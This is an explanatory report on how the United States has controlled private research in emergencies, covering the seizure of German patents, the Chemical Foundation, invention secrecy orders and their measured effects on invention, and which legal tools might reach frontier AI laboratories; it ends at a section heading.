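# How the United States has controlled private research in national emergencies, and which tools would fit AI laboratories

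## What does it mean for a government to control private research in an emergency?

Private research is research that firms, universities or individuals do outside government, whoever pays for it. In ordinary times, American officials mostly let researchers and their employers decide what to study, what to publish and what to patent. In wars and other crises, the US government has often intervened. Since 1917 it has confiscated patents that belonged to enemy companies, forbidden inventors to describe their own inventions, made nuclear research a state monopoly, and paid drug companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Officials relied on quite different laws to do this, most of which did not require the president to declare an emergency.

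### What officials may want from a laboratory

Control can mean six things here. The government can take a laboratory's results so that others can use them, as it did with German-owned patents in the First World War. It can keep results secret, as when the Patent Office orders an inventor not to disclose an invention. It can license research, so that only approved laboratories may do it. Since the early 2000s, for example, a private laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria has had to register with the federal government. It can stop research, temporarily or permanently, as in 2014, when it suspended funding for certain experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous. It can direct research, as it mostly did in the Second World War, when a federal office chose problems such as radar and contracted university and company laboratories to work on them. Finally, it can speed up work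 that companies already want to do, which was the purpose of Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme of 2020.

These aims often conflict. Secrecy slows research, since scientists cannot build on papers they never see. Seizing a patent spreads an invention to new users, which a secrecy order would prevent. A licence requirement becomes a ban if officials never grant the licence.

### Points of grip

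To control private research, officials need power over something the laboratory cannot easily do without, usually its money, materials, people, publications, patents or product releases.

Control through money has the most obvious gap, because a firm that funds its own research can ignore the conditions attached to government money. Materials are easier to control if they are rare and physical, because inspectors can count vials of a pathogen or kilograms of uranium. The government can also control people, both by granting or refusing the security clearances they need to work on a project and by restricting whom a laboratory may teach. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule matters a great deal to laboratories that hire from all over the world.

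Agencies have at times asked for prepublication review, in which researchers submit a paper to the agency before it appears, but the constitutional protection of speech is strongest at publication. Inventors who want a patent must describe the invention to a government office, so officials learn of it without having to search, but inventors who prefer a trade secret never file. Release is the last point at which the government can control research. A company cannot sell a vaccine until regulators allow it, or send a controlled item abroad without an export licence (government permission for that shipment), but by then most of the research is over and the company may already be using the result itself.

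Therefore, if a laboratory funds itself, publishes little, files no patents on its best work and holds back its newest product, officials have little to control except its materials and people. The leading AI companies come fairly close to that description.

### What an emergency adds in American law

A crisis does not by itself give the president new powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman claimed emergency authority to seize the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court stopped him. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) cites Justice Robert Jackson's warning in that case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." An official who wants to control a laboratory generally needs a statute or the laboratory's consent.

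The president can use some statutory powers only after formally declaring a national emergency. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure. The president proclaims the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. He must also name the provisions of law he intends to use before he can use them. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, he publishes a notice continuing it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Diamond explains that the original act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature, until a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that method unconstitutional.

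Only the president can start the process. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, and that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI had not moved since it went to committee in September.

A presidential declaration, by contrast, makes more than 120 statutory powers available, according to *President's Extraordinary Sanctions Powers* (2021) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York. Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that carry no real condition except the declaration. Yet in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared by 2021, presidents relied solely or mainly on one law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) describes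 IEEPA as a branch of the Trading with the Enemy Act, the 1917 law behind the patent seizures.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broad power over foreigners' economic interests but little power over nearly anything else. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires him to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially abroad. He may then block or regulate dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and demand records under oath. He may not restrict the export of informational materials, apart from some that export law already controls. He can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and then only from the foreigners he holds responsible. The act suits a laboratory's dealings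 with foreign customers or investors, but it is much less suited to a danger that begins and stays inside an American company, because the source of that threat is at home. The Supreme Court enforced the act's limits in February 2026, when it struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under it.

Other powers need no declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* describes some authorities as continuously available to the president, not only in war. Congress often passed such laws during a crisis and then left them in force, as it did with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. Agencies have also claimed in a crisis that an ordinary statute already gave them the power they needed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* gives the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which halted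 evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic on that theory, though the Supreme Court disagreed.

Other powers expire unless Congress renews them. The main example is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It began with seven sets of powers, and according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The whole act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the next expiry date for most of what remained. CBS News reported that the Trump administration was turning to the act again that October to raise fuel production, which suggests that it was still in force.

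While the Defense Production Act is in force, the president can make a firm take a government order and fill it ahead of other work (a rated order) whenever he judges this necessary for national defence, without first declaring an emergency. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow such orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Emergency declarations already affect some other powers under the act. Diamond notes that Trump used his 2025 energy emergency to invoke a waiver that removes limits on directing investment into industry. But no AI emergency was in force when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the AI company Anthropic with the act on February 24, 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

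The main American cases since 1917 stand on these footings:

| Case | Legal footing | Did it need a declared national emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of enemy-owned patents | Trading with the Enemy Act, 1917 | No, but it needed a war |
| Patent secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | No |
| Nuclear monopoly | Atomic Energy Acts, 1946 and 1954 | No |
| Cryptography controls | Export-control laws | In part, from the 1990s |
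| Pathogen registration | Standing statutes, mainly of 2002 | No |
| Funding pauses | Terms of federal grants | No |
| Second World War research contracts | Agreements that laboratories chose to sign | No, though Roosevelt had declared one |
| Rated orders | Defense Production Act, 1950, with periodic renewal | No |
| Operation Warp Speed | Contracts and appropriations, with some rated orders | No, though one was in force |
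| Export law on AI models, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | No |

The cryptography row shows that an emergency declaration can be routine. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists several titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", including one from August 1994 and one from August 2001. Presidents declared these emergencies to keep export rules in force when the statute behind them was about to expire. The rules on encryption software, which the Commerce Department took over in 1996, rested for years on an emergency of this kind. The 2001 emergency stayed in effect even after a permanent statute was enacted in 2018, and Trump renewed it in August 2025.

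### Five tests

Tools as different as a patent seizure and a vaccine contract are hard to compare without fixed questions. Five will do.

- Reach: whom the tool binds. A condition on federal grants binds the university that takes them and misses the start-up with private investors.
- Speed: how fast it takes effect. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company at once by sending it an "is-informed" letter, whereas a new regulation can take months or years.
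- Hold: whether the controlled thing stays controlled. Guards can keep plutonium in a vault, but nobody can call back a cipher that thousands of people have copied.
- Cost: what the tool costs the research. Secrecy may keep a discovery from a rival and also from the colleague who would have spotted the mistake in it.
- Exit: how it ends. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, while presidents have kept renewing the Iran emergency of November 1979.

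Exit, meaning how the controls end, is the test people most easily forget in a crisis. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog, reports that more than 40 national emergencies are still in force.

### AI laboratories and the case for haste

Frontier AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Training is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

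Most customers of these companies never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and return the answers. The company can cut off a user or withdraw the model from everyone at any time, but it permanently loses that power if it publishes the weights for download. Officials who restrict server access too late or too loosely can therefore tighten the rules afterward, but they can't recall weights that have already been published.

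Automated AI research means AI systems doing much of the research that produces better AI systems. Each improved system could help build the next, and progress might become too fast for a legislature that needs months to pass a bill. The strength of this effect is uncertain, since shortages of computing power or slow experiments could limit it. Suppose a laboratory, or someone who works there, warned that it had begun. The work would be happening inside a private company's data centres, perhaps long before any product came out, and officials would have no grant to withdraw and no paper or patent application to review. They would want a power they already had, and emergency law is the natural place to look for one.

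Lawyers disagree about how far existing laws would let the government oversee AI models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues wrote that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but they listed the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and IEEPA among the more promising existing laws. A 2026 article in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, dismissed IEEPA as a basis for government review of AI models because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. It also called the Defense Production Act an unlikely stable basis.

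One answer is to write the rules beforehand. In China, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to set up early warning and emergency response for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, California and members of Congress have proposed emergency shutdown powers, but none had become law as of late November 2026, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the planning itself is dangerous because fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers a habit among state and federal officials before any emergency has happened.

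## What did seizing enemy-owned patents do for American research?

Before the First World War, German firms dominated organic chemistry, which produced dyes, medicines and the ingredients of explosives. They received 70 percent of the American patents granted on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910 (Moser and Voena 2012, *Compulsory Licensing*). Because a patent lets its owner forbid others to make the invention, American companies could not lawfully copy the patented products, even after Britain's naval blockade cut off the supply. The last wartime shipment of German dyes arrived in March 1915.

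### From licensing to seizure

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on October 6, 1917, the same year it first let the Patent Office keep American inventions secret. The act at first let German owners keep their patents, but it allowed the president to license Americans to use them without the owners' consent, which is known as compulsory licensing. He delegated this task to the Federal Trade Commission. Under the section still in the U.S. Code in 1994, a licence protected its holder against infringement suits, and the holder paid the government up to 5 percent of gross sales. After the war, the courts would decide how much the owner was due.

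Few firms applied for licences. Sargeant and Creamer, in *Enemy Patents* (1945), counted only 76 licences, covering 206 patents, and blamed uncertainty about what licensees would owe and be allowed to do after the war. Firms had reason to worry, since 131 royalty suits were pending less than a year after the war officially ended. One group of these suits, over Du Pont's use of three German patents, was still before the Supreme Court in 1931 (opinion on FindLaw).

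The act also created the Alien Property Custodian, an official who took enemy-owned property into government hands, a step called vesting. Whether an owner counted as an enemy depended mostly on location. The Custodian could take patents from people and companies in Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and Turkey, and in the occupied parts of Belgium, France, Russia and the Balkans. A Belgian manufacturer behind German lines counted as an enemy owner even if he supported the Allies.

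At first the Custodian was a trustee who could sell property only to prevent waste. In March 1918 Congress let him dispose of it as though he owned it outright, and on November 4, a week before the armistice, it authorised him to seize patents. He went on to seize about 12,300 patents, nearly all of them after the fighting had stopped.

### The Chemical Foundation

The Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, wanted the patents to support a permanent American chemical industry. By default, the law required a public auction, where one rich company might have bought the best patents. Palmer's staff and the chemical manufacturers instead set up a buyer, the Chemical Foundation, which they incorporated in Delaware in February 1919. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc* (1926), the industry paid for the shares, but five trustees chosen under Palmer's direction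 held all the votes, and the charter capped dividends at 6 percent. The Foundation had to offer non-exclusive licences on equal terms to American citizens and American-controlled firms, and could license the government free of charge.

Francis Garvan, who had succeeded Palmer as Custodian, was also the Foundation's president, so he signed the patents over to a company he headed. The Foundation bought about 5,100 patents for $271,850, an average of a little over $50 each.

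The government later sued to undo its own sale, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents at nominal prices and protect a monopoly they had built during the war. The lower courts found no conspiracy or fraud, and the Supreme Court upheld the sale in October 1926. Justice Pierce Butler wrote that the Constitution does not forbid Congress to confiscate enemy property without payment, and that courts should read the act liberally because it was a war measure. He assumed that the price was far below the patents' value and that the same men had acted for both seller and buyer, but held that neither made the sale unlawful, because the men had no financial stake in the Foundation and the president had used it as an instrument of public policy. The former owners had no claim, so the price did not affect them.

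### What the patents left out

American firms now had the legal right to make German products but often couldn't make them. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green, even though it had bought help from a British company that had acquired a confiscated German plant. For a court case in 1923, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen from the German patents and failed. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in air, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but left out the particulars of the catalysts. Moser and Voena report that American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process.

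The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired both the American patents of the German company Bayer and all of Bayer's production machinery in the United States. But the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left at the works knew how to run the machines or make the 63 drugs the company was supposed to sell.

A patent is meant to explain the invention to the public in return for the monopoly. The seized patents contained much less information than that, partly because the people who wrote them had been careful about what they disclosed and partly because much of chemical manufacture was a craft learned at the plant.

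### Did American chemists invent more?

Moser and Voena tested whether the licences eventually led to more American invention. They collected 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 in the 19 broad classes of chemistry where American firms had licensed at least one enemy patent. The Patent Office divides those classes into 7,248 narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena compared the 336 subclasses in which firms took licences with the other 6,912.

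American patenting might have risen after the war in every subclass, because of tariffs or better scientific training. The test is whether it rose more where firms had licences, a method known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is:

American patents in a subclass in a given year = β × (1 if the subclass had a licence and the year is after 1918, otherwise 0) + γ × foreign patents in that subclass and year + a fixed level for the subclass + a fixed level for the year + error

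The fixed levels remove lasting differences between subclasses and anything that affected all of them in the same year. The extra patents per subclass per year associated with a licence, β, are estimated at 0.151, about 24 percent of the average of 0.619 patents after 1919. Without the term for foreign patents, the estimate is 0.255, or about 40 percent. Moser and Voena summarise the gain as about 20 percent.

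The gain first became statistically significant in 1927 and was strongest from the early 1930s. Patents took two to three years to grant, so the main rise in applications began around 1929, six to nine years after firms had taken most of the licences. This delay fits the story of the green indigo.

The comparison is fair only if patenting in the two groups of subclasses would have moved in parallel without licensing. It did before the war, but American firms chose which patents to license, and they tended to choose fields where Americans were weak. Moser and Voena therefore also compared subclasses by how many enemy patents were available for licensing, because the government had chosen which ones to offer. This method gave a larger estimated effect per licence, which suggests that the simpler method understates the gain. They also found that French inventors, who could not use the licences,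 did not patent more in the same subclasses.

The French check can't rule out the effect of American tariffs, which protected American producers but not French ones and may have mattered most where German competition had been strongest. A test within indigo helps because wartime shortages and tariffs affected all indigo technologies at once. American inventors still patented more in the licensed parts of indigo than in the rest.

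The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. Examiners file many patents under several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena kept only the primary ones, the gain fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for each additional licence still was. A comparison between fields also cannot give the total effect for the country. If firms moved chemists from other fields into the licensed ones, the comparison would show a gain even if American chemistry as a whole had invented no more than before. If knowledge spread from licensed fields to neighbouring ones, it would increase patenting in the comparison group and hide part of the benefit.

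Du Pont's records suggest that the gain may have come about because firms learned mainly by making the products themselves. Du Pont took 234 licences, and its patenting rose roughly four times as much for a licence of its own as for one held by another firm. Moser and Voena treat this as descriptive, because Du Pont may have picked fields that suited its own research.

### What it cost the German inventors

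*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that licensing was associated with a 30 percent increase in invention by the German firms whose patents Americans had licensed. Critics of compulsory licensing usually argue that inventors will invent less if governments take their patents, but these firms apparently did not.

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), an earlier and more detailed version of the paper, covers 79,591 chemical patents from the German patent office, with application dates from 1900 to 1930. The patents fall into 212 research fields, and Americans had licensed at least one patent in 101 of them. After 1918 German inventors applied for an average of 2.97 more patents a year in each of those 101 fields than changes in the other fields would predict, a 28 percent rise on the earlier average of 10.77.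 Some of these were probably weak patents filed for strategic reasons. Owners had to pay rising annual fees to keep a German patent in force, and among patents renewed for at least five years the rise was 17 percent. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition, so the threat of new rivals may have led the Germans to invent more.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The firms lost their American patents but kept their German ones, so they could still profit from new work at home. Only 50 firms had patents that Americans licensed, including very large firms such as Bayer and BASF, which merged with others into IG Farben in the mid-1920s. In the 2015 version, the firm-level estimate falls from 91 percent to 35 percent when the years after 1924 are excluded. German patenting also declined in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed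 patents.

The comparison group also has a flaw that better data would not fix. The Custodian seized German patents across chemistry, and 66 of the 111 fields without a licence had lost patents too. The study therefore measures what licensing added after seizure. If the confiscation discouraged German chemists in every field, the comparison would not show it.

German inventors resumed patenting in the United States despite any discouragement from the seizures. They received 259 US patents in these chemical classes in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Moser and Voena suggest that the harm to incentives may be small when a government licenses patents once, in an emergency. But owners who expected a seizure in every crisis might, for instance, file fewer patents and keep more secrets.

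### The Second World War

In 1942 President Roosevelt's administration tried to correct the mistakes of 1918. The new Custodian vested patents at once, while they could still help war production, and kept them instead of selling them. By early 1945 he held about 46,000 patents, patent applications and unpatented inventions, around 5 percent of all unexpired American patents. Sargeant and Creamer, who both worked in his office, report that any American applicant could get a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence on an enemy patent for the life of the patent, for a $15 fee. The licences were revocable because government lawyers doubted that an agency could permanently give away the use of public property. The Custodian promised notice and a hearing before he revoked a licence in the national interest.

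He also vested patents from occupied countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands, partly to stop the Germans from forcing the owners to sign them over. Licensees generally paid royalties on these patents, after governments-in-exile complained that free licences were unfair to allies.

To find users, the Custodian's staff published abstracts of about 8,000 chemical patents and sent a travelling library of patents around the industrial centres. In 1943 the Patent Office also published 2,964 seized applications, which it would normally have kept confidential, according to the librarian Michael White. By November 1944 the Custodian had issued 1,100 licences covering 8,181 patents, far more than the Federal Trade Commission had managed. But few of the inventions had reached a factory. In reports covering more than 400 licensed patents, firms had put 21 percent into production and were still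 researching another 56 percent.

Production of the antimalarial drug Atabrine was a clear success. Winthrop held the patents, and a seized company owned half of Winthrop. Under an agreement in May 1942, the firms let the Custodian decide on production, and 11 companies received royalty-free licences to make the drug for the government. Output rose from 40 million tablets in 1941 to more than 1.9 billion in 1943. The licences removed a legal obstacle, but they explain only part of the increase, because the government was also a guaranteed buyer and Winthrop already knew how to make the drug.

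### Whose patents the government could take

The government can keep a vested patent for as long as it wants, until the patent expires. After the First World War, Congress ordered some patents returned, but fewer than 3,000 that were still valid went back to their former enemy owners, and the licences on them stayed in force. The controls mostly ended because the patents expired.

The harder limit is that the power covers only enemy or other foreign owners. In 1926 the Supreme Court could disregard the low price the Foundation paid only because the patents' owners were enemies. If they had been Americans, the government would have owed them just compensation, and Justice Butler assumed that the Foundation's price was less than that. The confiscation power in IEEPA likewise applies only to foreign owners.

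The Custodian once tried to use enemy patents to open up American ones. Many of the seized patents covered improvements that were useless without rights to an earlier, basic patent, which an American company might own. His first licence forms therefore required licensees to share related patents of their own. Many companies refused to sign because they feared they would have to give up all their patent rights, so he dropped the clause before any company had shared a patent under it.

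## How do patent secrecy orders work, and what have they stopped?

In 1917 Congress gave the government power over American inventions as well as German ones. Granting a patent meant publishing a description of the invention, so if publication might help the enemy, the Commissioner of Patents could withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret until the war ended.

The power ended with the war, and Congress revived it on July 1, 1940, seventeen months before Pearl Harbor. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how the programme worked. Patent examiners sent applications that seemed to bear on defence to technical staff from four war agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. The inventor received a standard letter that forbade disclosure, suggested offering the invention to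 the government, and gave no means of appeal. At first an inventor who disobeyed lost only his patent rights. In 1941 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Officials issued about 11,200 orders during World War II, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They lifted nearly all on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year, most on nuclear inventions.

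*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that those remaining orders depended on a wartime law, and that a peace treaty with Japan would have forced the Patent Office to disclose the inventions. Congress therefore passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Truman signed on February 1, 1952. The act made the secrecy power permanent, limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it, and let inventors appeal.

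### One application, step by step

Suppose a small company with no government funding designs a radio antenna that radar has trouble detecting and applies for an American patent. The Patent and Trademark Office screens every application. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* summarises an October 2025 court filing in which the union said that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application.

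Screeners work from a secret list of sensitive subjects. The last version the government released in readable form dates from 1971 and included chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. When researchers obtained the 2009 list, officials had blacked out everything except broad headings such as "Vehicles".

If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing the antenna design *might* harm national security, he must show the application to the defence agencies. Anyone there who reads it signs a dated acknowledgment. If an agency concludes that publication *would* harm national security, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in an invention, usually because it paid for the work, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires only that the agency believe publication might do harm.

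The company would receive one of three kinds of order, which USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the Patent and Trademark Office, describes:

- A Type 1 order mainly prevents unlawful export. The company can still use the technical data widely at home and can apply for patents in certain friendly countries.
- A Type 2 order covers classified information, which the company must handle as it would any other classified material.
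- A Type 3 order is a general ban for cases that the other two don't fit.

The examiner keeps working on the application until it is ready to grant, then puts it on hold. Meanwhile the company may not publish or reveal the invention without permission. If it does, or if it files abroad without consent, the Commissioner can treat the invention as abandoned. The company then loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention. A deliberate violation is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as in 1941. Even inventors who have no secrecy order need a licence before they first file abroad, so that officials can look at American inventions before a foreign patent office does.

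The company can ask the Patent Office to lift or loosen the order, but the office forwards the request to a defence agency, which decides. The office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and about 20 to change one or permit a disclosure. If the request is refused, the company can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But it may not know why the agency thought the antenna dangerous, which would make the refusal hard to contest.

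### The claim for compensation

The company can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the antenna, but only once the Patent Office has told the company that its application would otherwise succeed. If the two sides can't settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair. For example, if it values the loss at $200,000, it can pay at most $150,000, and the company must sue for the rest or for a higher valuation.

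Proving the loss is much harder than filing the claim. The antenna has never been on sale, and the company can't show it to customers to find out what they would pay. In the video *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) points out that courts won't award speculative damages, so inventors are worst off when their inventions are most novel. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real."

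Some inventors do get money. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in May 2014. A judge dismissed part of their claim in 2015, and the government settled for $63,000 that December, according to documents in the *Invention Secrecy* collection of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has gathered secrecy records for decades.

### The emergency clause

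The yearly limit on orders has two exceptions. An order in force during a war continues until one year after hostilities end, and one in force during "a national emergency declared by the President" continues until six months after the emergency ends. The original act, in a copy released by the National Security Agency, has the same wording.

The exception applied from the first day because Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. Neither he nor his successors ended it. The National Emergencies Act terminated the powers that depended on old emergencies in September 1978, and the orders remained in force for six more months, into March 1979. For 27 years, therefore, agencies did not have to renew any secrecy order, and an inventor could wait decades without any official having to decide that secrecy was still necessary.

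Read literally, the clause should also suspend the yearly review during the dozens of emergencies in force today. The Patent Office does not apply it that way, since its 2025 notice describes one-year orders that agencies must renew. This is probably because presidents must now name the laws they are using, and they have mostly named IEEPA. A president could probably suspend the yearly review again by naming the secrecy law in a future declaration.

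### How many orders, and on whose inventions

The table gives counts by fiscal year, which ends on September 30. The figures through 2024 come from the Patent Office, as published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders apply to private inventors whose work the government neither paid for nor owns.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
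|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures are less certain. Hansen gives the total and the John Doe count, but the numbers of new and lifted orders come from an unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, although the difference between them exactly matches the change in the total.

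New secrecy orders rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024, but none of the 356 orders in 2024 was a John Doe order, the type imposed on private inventors. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders, up from 33 in 2020, and the Air Force requested 113, up from 4. Classified material, which Type 2 orders cover, also accounts for more of the orders. Defense Department agencies requested 103 Type 2 orders in 2024, up from one in 2020.

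Over those five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, about 11 percent. Their share was larger in fiscal 2018, when the Federation of American Scientists counted 43 John Doe orders among 85 new ones. The annual number of John Doe orders has since swung sharply, from 29 to 1 to 25 to 0, which may partly reflect how officials classified the cases. The published figures don't show how many of the 6,543 orders now in effect cover private inventions.

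An ordinary applicant is very unlikely to receive a secrecy order. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so even in 2024 it issued about one order for every 1,700 applications.

The total keeps growing because agencies lift so few orders. Two cryptographic inventions from the Second World War remained secret until 2000. An inventor whose order is lifted may find that the patent no longer has much value. The federation's lists show six patents granted in fiscal 2014 on formerly secret applications, and three in 2015. When the federation asked about the inventions released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record that any had become patents.

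### What the wartime orders did to invention

Secrecy orders are now so rare and so concentrated on military work that their effect on research would be hard to measure. The wartime programme was large enough to study, and it ended almost all at once. Gross first circulated his study of it in 2019 as *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* and published it in *Management Science* in 2023.

He combined records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted from 1920 to 1979 with the files of three wartime agencies. The files identified 8,475 applications that officials ordered secret, about three-quarters of all such applications. They also listed about 19,000 applications that officials reviewed and left alone, which he could use as a comparison group. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb programme, because officials kept those secret after 1945.

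In a few fields, officials at the peak ordered secrecy for most of a year's patent applications: 61 percent in radar, 71 percent in cryptography and 62 percent in a class that covered synthetic rubber. Many of these inventions also had civilian uses.

Gross first asked whether secrecy changed what patent owners did after the war. He measured the share of each owner's applications in a field that officials had made secret between 1940 and 1945, and checked whether the owner filed any patents in that field in five-year periods before and after. In simplified form:

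Did the owner patent in this field in this period? (1 or 0) = β for the period × share of wartime applications made secret + a fixed level for that owner in that field + a fixed level for the period + error

In 1946–50, an owner whose applications had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in the field than an otherwise similar owner who had almost none made secret (β = −0.27). The gap was about 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60. In the late 1930s, before any orders, there was no significant gap.

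Small owners (those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940) reacted much more strongly, with an estimate of −0.67 for 1946–50. Gross found no significant effect for owners with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the federal agency that financed much wartime research. These owners already had the government as a customer. Small firms without such contracts could not sell their inventions or develop them openly, and often seem to have moved to something else.

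These owners may have kept inventing but stopped filing for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because earlier work suggests that large firms are the most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets, and large firms changed least here. This evidence is indirect, and patent data can't settle the question.

Next he looked at whether other inventors built on the secret work. He couldn't just compare secret patents with public ones, because officials had chosen important inventions, and later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. Instead, he used the programme's sudden end, which meant that an application filed in 1940 might spend five years under secrecy but one filed in early 1945 spent only months. If secrecy discouraged later work, the older secret patents should have been cited less, relative to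 public patents from their own year, than the newer ones.

Among patents whose owners had no research contracts, the longer secrecy of those filed in 1940 rather than 1945 reduced the chance of ever being cited by an estimated 13 percentage points. Secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left public. Those filed in 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited, presumably because they were important inventions that had spent little time hidden.

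The loss was temporary. Patents filed three or four years after the secret patents were less likely to cite the ones kept secret longest, but the difference faded in later patents. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention.

There are good reasons to believe the result, but it has limits. The share of reviewed applications that officials made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from officials becoming choosier as the war went on. Gross finds no effect on owners' citations of their own earlier patents, as one would expect, since an order can't hide an invention from its inventor. But the effect disappears when he includes the contractors, who could often get permission to share inventions with one another. He also can't see the earliest follow-on work, because the Patent Office began printing citations only in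 1947. As a check, he traced new technical words from the titles of wartime patents into later titles and found a similar pattern.

His only good evidence on commercial use came from Du Pont, which had received more secrecy orders than any other company. He searched five editions of its product catalogue, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 new chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Secrecy seems to have delayed the products rather than prevented them. Customers may have lost less than the inventors, since other companies could have sold substitutes.

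Nobody knows how much the secrecy orders reduced American invention overall. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the loss was modest, but there is no clean comparison group to confirm it.

### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also used the new words to test whether secret inventions had leaked into print. If they had, their vocabulary should have spread during the war. He tracked words from the titles of secret and public patents through the full text of other patents and the books that Google had scanned. Until 1945 there was no difference between the two groups. Then the words from secret patents became much more common and stayed so for at least a decade. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in the scanned books.

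This is fairly strong evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view. It doesn't show that they stayed out of foreign hands, because a spy who copied an application would leave no trace in a library. Ordinary military classification also hid much of the same technology, so the patent orders were probably only partly responsible for the secrecy.

### The First Amendment objection

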